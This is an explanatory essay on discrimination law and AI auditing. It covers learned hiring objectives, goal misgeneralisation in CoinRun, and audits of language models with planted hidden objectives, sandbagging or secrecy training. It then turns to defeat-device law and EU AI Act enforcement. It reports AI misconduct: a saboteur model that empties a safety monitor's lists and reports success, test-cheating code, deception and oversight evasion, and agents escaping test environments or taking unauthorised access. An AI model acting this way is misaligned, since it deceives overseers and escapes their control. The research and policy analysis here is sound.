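Several people can influence one automated rejection. Supervisors rated past employees, a vendor chose those ratings as the model's target, and an employer bought the model and set the cut-off. The Texas law applies to those who develop and deploy the system. If the supervisors were prejudiced but the vendor and employer acted in good faith, the law does not cover the only people who intended to disadvantage anyone.

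A training target that matches a firm's real aim can still reflect other people's prejudice, and comparing the target with the aim would not reveal it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that trains a model to find the salespeople who will sell the most. Its customers prefer to buy from white staff, so the model favours white applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues class this as disparate treatment, even if the model never receives anyone's race. The Office of Legal Counsel likewise regards hiring based on customers' racial preferences as intentional discrimination. It is less clear that this covers a firm that never noticed the pattern.

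Cen and colleagues mention that some lawyers have begun to consider whether the intent could be the model's own, because "reasoning" models write out what look like reasons. Those reasons are unreliable evidence, as Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations of its hiring decisions showed.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should apply standards that don't depend on actual intent to the people who design, deploy and use AI, instead of looking for intent in the software, which only acts on their behalf. If liability depends on a state of mind, they argue, companies could escape it by letting software act for them. The law can already prevent this by presuming that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or by holding them to a standard of conduct such as reasonable care, whatever they had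 in mind. Their main examples are defamation and copyright.

The first method is hard to transfer to American discrimination law. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that foreseeing a harmful effect on women is not enough to show intent; the official must have acted at least partly *because of* that effect. The second method transfers more easily, and Colorado used it in its 2024 law, though the legislature later dropped it. A duty of reasonable care could reach a developer who meant well but never checked what a model had learned. But what counts as reasonable depends on the techniques available, and if none can dependably find a learned objective, a developer who did not find it may still have taken reasonable care.

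### Direct discrimination without a motive

In European law, direct discrimination does not require a motive. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some biased algorithms discriminate directly, although most writers treat them as indirect discrimination. The distinction matters in practice because a firm may justify indirect discrimination, but the law does not let anyone justify direct discrimination, except on grounds of age or under narrow exceptions.

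The main precedent is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). An English council let people over the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, swim for free at its pool. Mr James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but the House of Lords ruled that it had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have swum for free if he had been a woman.

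An algorithm can discriminate directly if it learns to use a feature that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, even if no developer chose that feature. It may also do so if the characteristic itself influences its decisions, as it can influence a manager who is unaware of his own bias. On this view, an employer in Europe that used the hiring models tested by Karvonen and Marks could be liable if a model accepted one of two otherwise identical CVs and rejected the other because of the candidate's race or sex, even if everyone involved meant well.

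Of the legal concepts discussed here, the ground of a decision is the closest to a learned objective, because it concerns what a system responds to. But a court would ask only whether that ground is a protected characteristic or inseparable from one. System B, the hiring system, rejected everyone with a long career gap. Such a gap is not a protected characteristic, and it is separable from sex because most women had no such gap. A claim against System B would therefore have to be for indirect discrimination.

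### A well-meaning developer in court

This suggests that a developer who means well can pass tests of both intent and outcomes with a system that has learned a bad objective. To check this with the police-school model, suppose that 40% of male and 40% of female applicants have belonged to a sports club, and that the model selects half of the club members of each sex and nobody else. It selects 20% of each sex, so its impact ratio is 1. Nobody intended to discriminate, which satisfies Texas law and rules out disparate treatment. There is no disparity, so there is no disparate impact or indirect discrimination to justify. Club membership is not inseparable from sex, so the model does not discriminate directly either. At this stage, it is correct to conclude that the model does not discriminate.

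The school then recruits in a town where 40% of men but only 20% of women have belonged to a club. The model selects 20% of the men and 10% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.5. A rejected woman can now bring a disparate impact claim. The school will reply that the model predicted supervisors' ratings accurately, which would probably satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel. New data may not refute this defense, because the school learns the ratings only of the recruits it hired, all of whom were club members. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem.

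The claimant has a better chance at the last step. On the old records, ranking by club membership worked about as well as predicting the rating directly, so there is a good chance that a model built without signs of club membership would be about as accurate and have a smaller gap. She could win by showing that such a model exists, even if nobody found out what the first model had learned. Searching for a less discriminatory model can therefore sometimes replace a bad learned objective, though it cannot repair a bad training target. But the claimant would have to wait for the disparity to appear, and might lose if the court demanded exactly equal accuracy.

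If the school never recruits in such a town, no gap between men and women appears. The model still rejects excellent candidates of both sexes because they never joined a club. They have reason to complain, and the school gets worse recruits than it could, but nobody has legally discriminated against them, because discrimination law does not require employers to choose well.

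## Can an auditor find an objective that the outputs do not show?

The police school would still want to know that its model looks for signs of club membership, ideally before recruiting in a town where that puts women at a disadvantage. Reading the code would not reveal this, because the training target in the code is the supervisors' rating. Researchers have tested how well auditors can find such things by planting hidden objectives and habits in models and having other people or models look for them. Success rates vary widely with what the auditor can see and how the model acquired the hidden objective or habit.

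### A correct target and a wrong objective

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the video game CoinRun to show how a model can have the right training target and learn something else. The game's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers gave the agent (the program that chooses the moves) 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there.

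The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles well, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Training had not discouraged this, because an agent that heads right and an agent that seeks the coin earn the same 10 points on every training level. Heading right also seems to be easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different objective from the one its developers rewarded. Merely getting stuck or dying would be a more ordinary failure.

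They also describe how an observer could infer the objective from behaviour:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Here τ is what the agent did and R is an objective that might explain it. The training levels cannot separate the two objectives, because both predict the same moves there. But suppose the coin is in the middle of the level, and a coin-seeking agent would miss it 5% of the time while an agent heading right would miss it 80% of the time. A single missed coin then multiplies the odds in favour of "heads right" by 16.

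Even then, the agent might have learned to seek the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that the part of the system that predicts future rewards had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses moves. A trained system may therefore not have one objective that an auditor could write down.

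Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them throughout the level. But the developers had to know to vary the coin's position. Similarly, the police school would need examples of good recruits who had never joined a club, and somebody would first have to notice that its records contained hardly any.

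The police school's model for ranking applicants made a mistake similar to the game-playing agent's, although Langosco and colleagues say that ability and goal are harder to separate in models that learn from labelled examples than in such agents.

### A model with a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their auditors did not know what they were looking for, whereas Langosco and colleagues knew where the coin was. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the audited model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. All of these habits came from one concealed objective, which was to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during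 training.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how other researchers reproduced the target using an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on synthetic documents and on demonstrations of the behaviour. They also trained it to favour some answers over others so that it would not disclose its objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in the original game found the objective. This is encouraging, but four attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and the teams could not play again once they knew the answer.

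Anthropic therefore built an AI auditor that could start afresh each time, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). The auditor could chat with the target, search its training data, and use interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal numbers into something more readable. It found the objective in 13% of runs, and often got stuck on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

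That improvement is smaller than it looks. If runs succeeded independently, at least one of just four runs would give a right answer 43% of the time. Either the auditors tended to fail together, or the right answer was hard to recognise among the wrong ones.

Both the interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to winning the game. Anthropic later explained that the tools worked by helping the auditor trace the odd habits to the training data that caused them. In 2026 it repeated the game without giving the auditor that data, and the auditor found the objective less than 3% of the time with the older internal tools.

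A new tool, the natural language autoencoder, raised this to between 12% and 15%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. One copy of the model turns a set of internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so nobody has to supply correct explanations.

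A close reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. In one case, the tool described a text as being about someone wearing a white jacket, although the text contained no such phrase. An auditor can catch that kind of mistake by reading the text but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning the same way, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and supporting evidence from other methods. The tool's training target, like the police school's, is only a stand-in for what its users want. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the tool on auditing tasks, such as working out whether a hint had misled a model. Its results on every task improved early in training, but further training could make some of them worse.

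### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench compares auditing tools on many more targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models. Half the models learned from example conversations and half from documents describing the behaviour. The team then gave every model either weaker or stronger training not to admit its behaviour.

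The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried a different approach on the same models. They trained an add-on, called an introspection adapter, to make any model it was attached to describe its own behaviours. They trained it on several hundred models whose behaviours were already known. This method requires control of the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and many variants of the same base model.

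| Target | What the auditor could use | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude variant with a hidden objective | Chat, training data and internal tools | 13% of runs, 42% when pooled | Anthropic, 2025 |
| The same variant | Older internal tools, without the training data | Under 3% | Anthropic, 2026 |
| The same variant | Natural language autoencoder, without the training data | 12–15% | Anthropic, 2026 |
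| All 56 AuditBench models | Chat only | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| All 56 AuditBench models | Best tool that uses only inputs and outputs | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| All 56 AuditBench models | Introspection adapter | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |
| AuditBench models taught by documents, weaker secrecy training | Chat only, then the average with internal tools | 40.2%, then 46.9% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
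| AuditBench models taught by examples, stronger secrecy training | Average across all tools | 22.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |

The first three rows are not directly comparable with the rest, because finding one objective behind dozens of habits is harder than noticing that a model flatters people. The adapter's lead is also doubtful. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but the current version of AuditBench reports 58.0%, which would cut the lead to about one point.

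On models with the stronger secrecy training, the auditor did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. One reason is that an auditor can have the right evidence and not know how to use it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. An internal tool picked out features related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also notes that activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's internal numbers in words, have not clearly helped auditing agents.

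The tools did help with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when someone mentioned specific legislation. Using chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that surfaced internal features about AI governance, the auditor knew to ask about policy and succeeded in 8 runs. But the auditor succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used only inputs and outputs.

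### Behaviour is easier to find than the reason for it

Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter to the copy of the Marks model and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers described 16 of the model's 52 planted biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. But the answers never mentioned that the model was trying to score well with reward models.

If an auditor had the developer correct all 16 biases on that list, 36 would remain. Knowing the objective would help the auditor predict the others, including some that, like one of the 16, nobody had trained into the model directly.

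"Access to outputs" can also mean very different things. An auditor in New York may receive only a table of past decisions. AuditBench's auditor could ask the model any question, and some of its best tools went further, for instance by writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) counts these as black-box techniques because they use no internal numbers, but some go beyond what a standard interface allows.

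Cywiński and colleagues tested a case close to discrimination law. They trained a model on 500 questions whose answers depended on the user's sex, always answering as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man), and trained it to deny knowing the user's sex. A smaller model then had to guess which sex the answers assumed. When the auditor supplied the opening words of the trained model's reply, the guesses were right over 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The method worked as well on a model with a hidden instruction, but much less well on one with a secret word.

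Internal tools improved the guesses too, but by less. A model may not need to use the secret to refuse a direct question, so there may be nothing for the tools to read at that moment. The researchers also found that an earlier version of their experiment had made internal tools look unrealistically good on the secret-word model. They had mixed too little unrelated conversation into the model's training, which left traces of the secret in its internal numbers.

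### The case for testing behaviour

These results give some support to the view that well-designed behavioural tests find most of what matters. In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to reveal the unintended objective. In AuditBench, the best tool that used only inputs and outputs did about as well as the best one that needed the model's weights. Behavioural tests can also find problems that the testers did not plant. Anthropic's *Petri*, an automated auditor that converses with models, elicited deception and attempts to undermine oversight across 14 leading models.

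Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three of five models to sabotage Anthropic's work. One saboteur, told to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied the lists of what the monitor was supposed to detect and reported that the repair had succeeded. A human auditor working from about 2,100 automated test conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

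On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report and average scores did not separate the other two saboteurs from the innocent models. The human found those two by reading the worst conversations. An average can also hide this kind of evidence in a bias audit. Treutlein and colleagues also made the test easier by not training their saboteurs to conceal anything.

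Critics of behavioural tests worry that artificial conversations give misleading results. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Their measure of how hard the conversations were to distinguish from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. The lack of realism had apparently not distorted that result. But using natural language autoencoders, Anthropic found signs that Claude treated 26% of the problems in a popular coding test as an evaluation, compared with under 1% of real conversations, so good behaviour in a test still needs cautious interpretation.

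On this evidence, behavioural tests are the best place to start. They work well when auditors try the conditions in which the behaviour appears, but they have been much less successful at finding the hidden objective in the Claude variant.

### What a clean audit is worth

Every AuditBench model had something to find, and the auditor was not penalized for making nine wrong guesses. An auditor of a real hiring system might have ten suspicions and no way of knowing whether any of them is right.

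*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, included innocent models for this reason. The researchers gave auditors five models, two of which were trained to do worse on some tests than they could. Using conversations, prompts and internal signals, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three innocent ones. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the experiment shows that false accusations are a serious problem.

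The opposite error is harder to measure, because an auditor who finds nothing does not learn what the audit missed. If the chance that a model has a bad hidden objective is p, and an audit would find it with probability d, then the chance that it is still there after an audit that finds nothing is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

assuming the audit raises no false alarms. Suppose p is 10%. With AuditBench's best output-only rate of 58%, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 4.5%. With the average rate on its hardest models, 22.2%, the chance falls only to 8%. For a real system, nobody knows p or d.

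Planted objectives are an uncertain guide to d. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that this kind of extra training concentrates its changes in a small part of the mathematical difference between the old and new models. An objective that a model learns gradually during its main training may be more spread out, and so harder to find. But researchers usually train their test models to hide the planted objective. Nobody would have trained the police school's model to hide its preference, which might make that preference easier to find.

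Finding an internal signal does not prove that a model has a hidden objective either, because a signal can be present without directing what the model does. One tool that Cywiński and colleagues used sometimes returned words for both sexes, and the mortgage model's internal difference between Black and white names changed decisions only when researchers magnified it.

Internal signals are more useful as a source of ideas for behavioural tests. If an auditor found features related to sports clubs in the police school's model, they would then submit pairs of applications that differ only in club membership and compare the rankings. An auditor could also get the idea for this test from the training records, since nearly all the highly rated recruits had belonged to a club. But those recruits probably shared many other traits, and an auditor with only the records would have to decide which traits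 to test.

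## What could a regulator require of a system that passes its tests?

New York's Local Law 144 gives an auditor no right to see a model's training records or its internal numbers. A regulator could require more, even of a system that passes its tests. The five kinds of requirement below already exist in law or practice, though mostly not for hiring software.

| Requirement | What it can catch | Main cost | Where it exists |
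|---|---|---|---|
| Wider tests, and monitoring in use | Bad behaviour in conditions that someone lists or that occur in use | Designing the tests, and harm that occurs before monitoring detects it | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| Justifying the training target and comparing alternatives | A badly chosen target | Expert time, and sometimes a little accuracy | European discrimination law, American lending |
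| Access to training records and internals | Signs of a learned objective | Security risks, scarce experts and false alarms | EU code of practice, company pledges |
| A ban on a design feature | A known bad feature, even in a system that passes every test | Loss of legitimate uses of the feature | Car emissions law |
| Refusing or limiting use | Harm in conditions that nobody can test well | Loss of the system's benefits | EU code of practice, for the most advanced models |

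### Wider tests and monitoring in use

The simplest requirement is to test more conditions. An auditor can take a real CV, change one feature at a time and see whether the decision changes. If a system uses 40 yes-or-no features, this takes 40 altered copies of each CV. Changing every pair of features takes another 780, still very few compared with the 1.1 trillion possible combinations. Such a test would probably expose a rule that depends on one or two of the listed features, but it could miss a rule that depends on five of them or on something nobody listed.

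Monitoring catches some problems that the auditor didn't test for, because real applicants have features the auditor didn't foresee. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their systems perform in use. But monitoring detects a problem only after it has affected people. An employer can sometimes invite a wrongly rejected applicant back, but many other harms are permanent.

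The EU has more detailed rules for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets safety and security requirements for companies that sign it. They must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers. They must also show that test results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, for instance by documenting how the two settings differ.

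Signatories must update their risk assessment if a model's tools or uses change materially. This would help if a recruitment system later gained control over who sees job advertisements. After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. They normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

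### A duty to justify the target

Courts usually require an employer to justify its model only after a claimant has shown a disparity. A regulator could require the justification even when no one has shown one. The developer would have to state what the model predicts, why that is a good measure of what the employer wants, and which other targets it considered. If the manufacturer of the hospital software had written such a document, a doctor could have objected to the choice of cost as the target before any patient lost a place.

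The AI Act requires part of this, since providers of high-risk systems must record the training target, but recording the target is easier than defending it.

Developers could also search for alternative models when tests show no disparity. American lenders mostly look for a model with a smaller gap between groups, so two models with no gap look equally good to them. A developer could instead train several models that are about equally accurate and compare their decisions on real applications. If the decisions differ for certain applicants, the training data did not settle how to treat those people, and someone can look at what they have in common. This method requires no theory of what any model has learned, but it fails if all the models make the same mistake, as they might if every good recruit in the police school's records had belonged to a sports club.

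General-purpose models have no single task whose target a developer could defend. The EU code instead requires a model specification, which describes how the developer intends the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. An auditor can look for behaviour that departs from it. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes criteria for judging these documents, such as whether the system prompts in them match those that outsiders have extracted from the model.

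### Access to records and internals

Under the AI Act, authorities can inspect the documentation and training data of a high-risk system. They can see its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Even source code would not usually reveal a learned objective.

The EU code allows for deeper access. Under the code, evaluators should receive, "as appropriate", the model's internal numbers, its written reasoning and relevant training data. That wording leaves developers considerable room to decide how much to hand over. For most risks, 20 business days is considered enough time to design, run and analyse an evaluation. A developer must also bring in outside evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one that it has already shown to be safe.

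In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator inside a company could follow a model through training and ask for records that an outsider would not know existed. But these pledges are not legally binding, and an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. A law could specify what evaluators are entitled to access and let them report directly to a regulator.

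It is uncertain how much a regulator would learn from access. In the experiments with planted objectives and habits, auditors' success rates ranged from under 3% to about 59%. Access also creates a security risk, since a model's weights could be stolen through any additional person who can reach them.

### The ban on defeat devices

Car makers in the EU need official approval for each type of car. Until 2017, the main exhaust test took place in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, at a temperature between 20 and 30°C, and every manufacturer knew the procedure in advance.

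*Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* combines this outcome test with a rule about design. It bans defeat devices, which are design elements that sense conditions such as temperature or speed and use that information to make the emission controls less effective "in normal vehicle operation and use". A car with a defeat device is illegal even if its laboratory results are excellent. The main exception is for devices needed to protect the engine from damage or accident and keep the car safe to drive.

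Volkswagen's diesel software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Notice of Violation* (2015). When these readings matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

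The official test did not expose any of this. For a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the American limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The EU had banned defeat devices years earlier, which made the software illegal, but it took a wider test to find it. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that no European or national authority had looked for a defeat device before September 2015. The EU has since added road tests, and manufacturers must now disclose software strategies that alter emission controls.

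A later case more closely resembles System B, the hiring system that rejects applicants with long career gaps. Volkswagen replaced the original software with a version in which exhaust treatment was fully effective only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. This software could pass a test without detecting it, because laboratories test at temperatures within that range. In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice ruled that it was still a defeat device, since colder weather and higher roads are normal in Europe.

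The Court also interpreted the exception strictly. A manufacturer must show an immediate risk of engine damage that would make driving dangerous, and that no other technical solution was available when the car was approved. Even then, the exception does not cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year. So the ban has its own justification stage, including a search for alternatives, but it is triggered by a design feature rather than a difference between groups.

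Such a ban is harder to apply to AI. Engineers write a car's emission software, so an inspector can find the instruction that checks the steering wheel to detect a test, but nobody writes the rules that a model learns. A regulator could already forbid a company to train a hiring model to behave differently during audits. To cover learned rules too, it would have to define the banned feature by its effect, for instance as any tendency to treat applicants worse in foreseeable conditions than in the test. Inspectors would need wider tests to find violations, but a developer could no longer defend itself by pointing to the test it had passed.

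The AI Act also bans some systems outright. It has forbidden most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A developer cannot escape either ban by showing that its system is accurate or treats groups equally. But an outsider can recognise these banned uses fairly easily, unlike a hidden preference in a hiring model.

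### When no test is good enough

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that people cannot safely test some AI systems. It focuses on long-term planning agents, which favour plans they expect to serve a goal well over a long period. Such an agent can pursue almost any goal better if nobody can switch it off or change the goal, so a capable enough agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

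A tester could give the agent a chance to escape. If the agent recognises the test, it has a reason to behave well, so the tester learns little. If it doesn't recognise the test and can escape, the test itself could cause the disaster. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, not just from releasing them. They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

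The argument is strong if such an agent exists, but it applies only to a system that plans for a long-term goal and is capable enough to defeat the tester's precautions. A program that ranks CVs meets neither condition. Regulators would also have to set a capability limit without being able to test systems beyond it, and a limit set too low would rule out useful systems.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 support regulating how AI systems are built and tested, as well as their release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A rule that applied only once a model was released would have come too late. The incidents do not show that either system had a long-term goal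 of its own.

A milder approach is to allow a system only in conditions its developer has tested, and to require a safety case for any wider use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to advanced AI, including decisions about using a system inside the company that built it. OpenAI proposed safety cases in September 2026.

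In a safety case, a passed test is one piece of evidence, and the developer must also explain why the result should hold in real use. For a hiring system, one step in that argument would be that the tested applicants resemble the real ones. An assessor could compare the two groups and reject the case if they differed, without knowing what the model had learned. However, the developer writes the argument and chooses most of the evidence. An assessor who lacks the time or expertise to look for conditions the argument omits may approve an unsafe system because the document is persuasive.

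### What the EU code requires on propensities

The EU code is unusual in naming model propensities, which Samwald and colleagues define as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". They list ten that could be sources of large-scale risk, including discriminatory bias, misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, and collusion with other AI systems. Another entry groups "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "power-seeking".

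A propensity is closer to a learned objective than a test result is. System B has a propensity to reject people with career gaps even while it is processing applicants who have none, so its test results do not show it. But a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, not the reason for that behavior. An auditor could establish that System B rejects people with gaps without learning whether it selects for recent experience, uninterrupted work or something else.

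Developers who sign the code must consider propensities when they identify risks, and must describe their model's propensities in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI. They must also evaluate the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" (affordances include the tools and systems it can use). The "and/or" seems to allow a developer to focus on capabilities for some risks.

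Capabilities again matter more than tendencies when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must define measurable risk levels by what the model can do, and may add what it tends to do. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before proceeding. It must also explain to the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. To identify those conditions carefully, the developer would have to think about what its tests had left out.

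One exemption lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a new model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an earlier model accepted as safe. The new model must also have no known differences, including in propensities, that would materially increase the risk, and there must be no reason to foresee new kinds of harm. An undiscovered learned objective is not a known difference, so a model with a worse objective and ordinary scores could qualify.

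The code is also a poor tool against hiring bias. Developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The code lists non-discrimination only among examples of other risks to consider, and a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Hiring bias also occurs in small models, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. When the code's chairs drafted the safety chapter, they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

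### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

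It is unclear whether these powers cover models still in testing. Some lawyers believe the AI Act does not apply to such models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told journalists the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the official is right, a developer can become subject to the Act because of something its model did before release.

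On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports.

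Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that by early December the AI Office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Office does not appear to have since imposed a fine or restricted a model under these powers. The questions that have been made public are about containment, evaluation and incidents, so there is little evidence yet of how the AI Office would judge a bad propensity in a model that had caused no incident.

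### Objections to regulating what a system tends to do

Many of these duties are vague. Two experts could disagree about whether a model is misaligned with human values, and the code specifies no measurement that would settle the disagreement. Because the code's risk levels must be measurable, developers have a reason to define them by capabilities, for which tests already exist, and leave propensities out. A regulator could reduce the vagueness by publishing examples, as courts do when they decide cases. But detailed criteria would also give developers something to train for, as the four-fifths rule did.

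Companies also object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to limit who sees the information, but a weak reason to withhold it from regulators. The code requires companies to give the AI Office unredacted reports, but lets them omit sensitive commercial details from the published summaries. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

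The technical objection is more serious. If auditors miss many planted objectives and sometimes flag models that have none, a regulator that banned every model with a suspicious internal signal would make many mistakes. A duty to search for bad objectives and document the search is more realistic at present than a duty to certify that a model has none.

A regulator could also punish a disposition that harms no one. The mortgage model's internal differences between Black and white names hardly affected its ordinary decisions, so forcing a developer to remove them could cost money and make the model worse without helping any applicant. But a regulator that always waits for harm will act too late. The defeat-device rule is a sensible compromise because it covers features that have a bad effect in conditions one can reasonably expect, even if the official test never includes those conditions.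 It would not cover a preference that appears only when researchers multiply an internal signal by 40.

### Applying the requirements to career gaps

System B passed because its test included nobody with a long career gap. A test with matched CVs would expose the problem quickly and cheaply. An auditor would add a long gap to CVs that System B had accepted, and it would reject all the altered CVs.

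Monitoring would also work, but slowly. At System B's selection rates in real use, the employer would need about 415 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. By then, System B would have rejected about 37 women whom System A would have selected. A small employer might take years to receive that many applications, though the vendor could combine data from all its customers.

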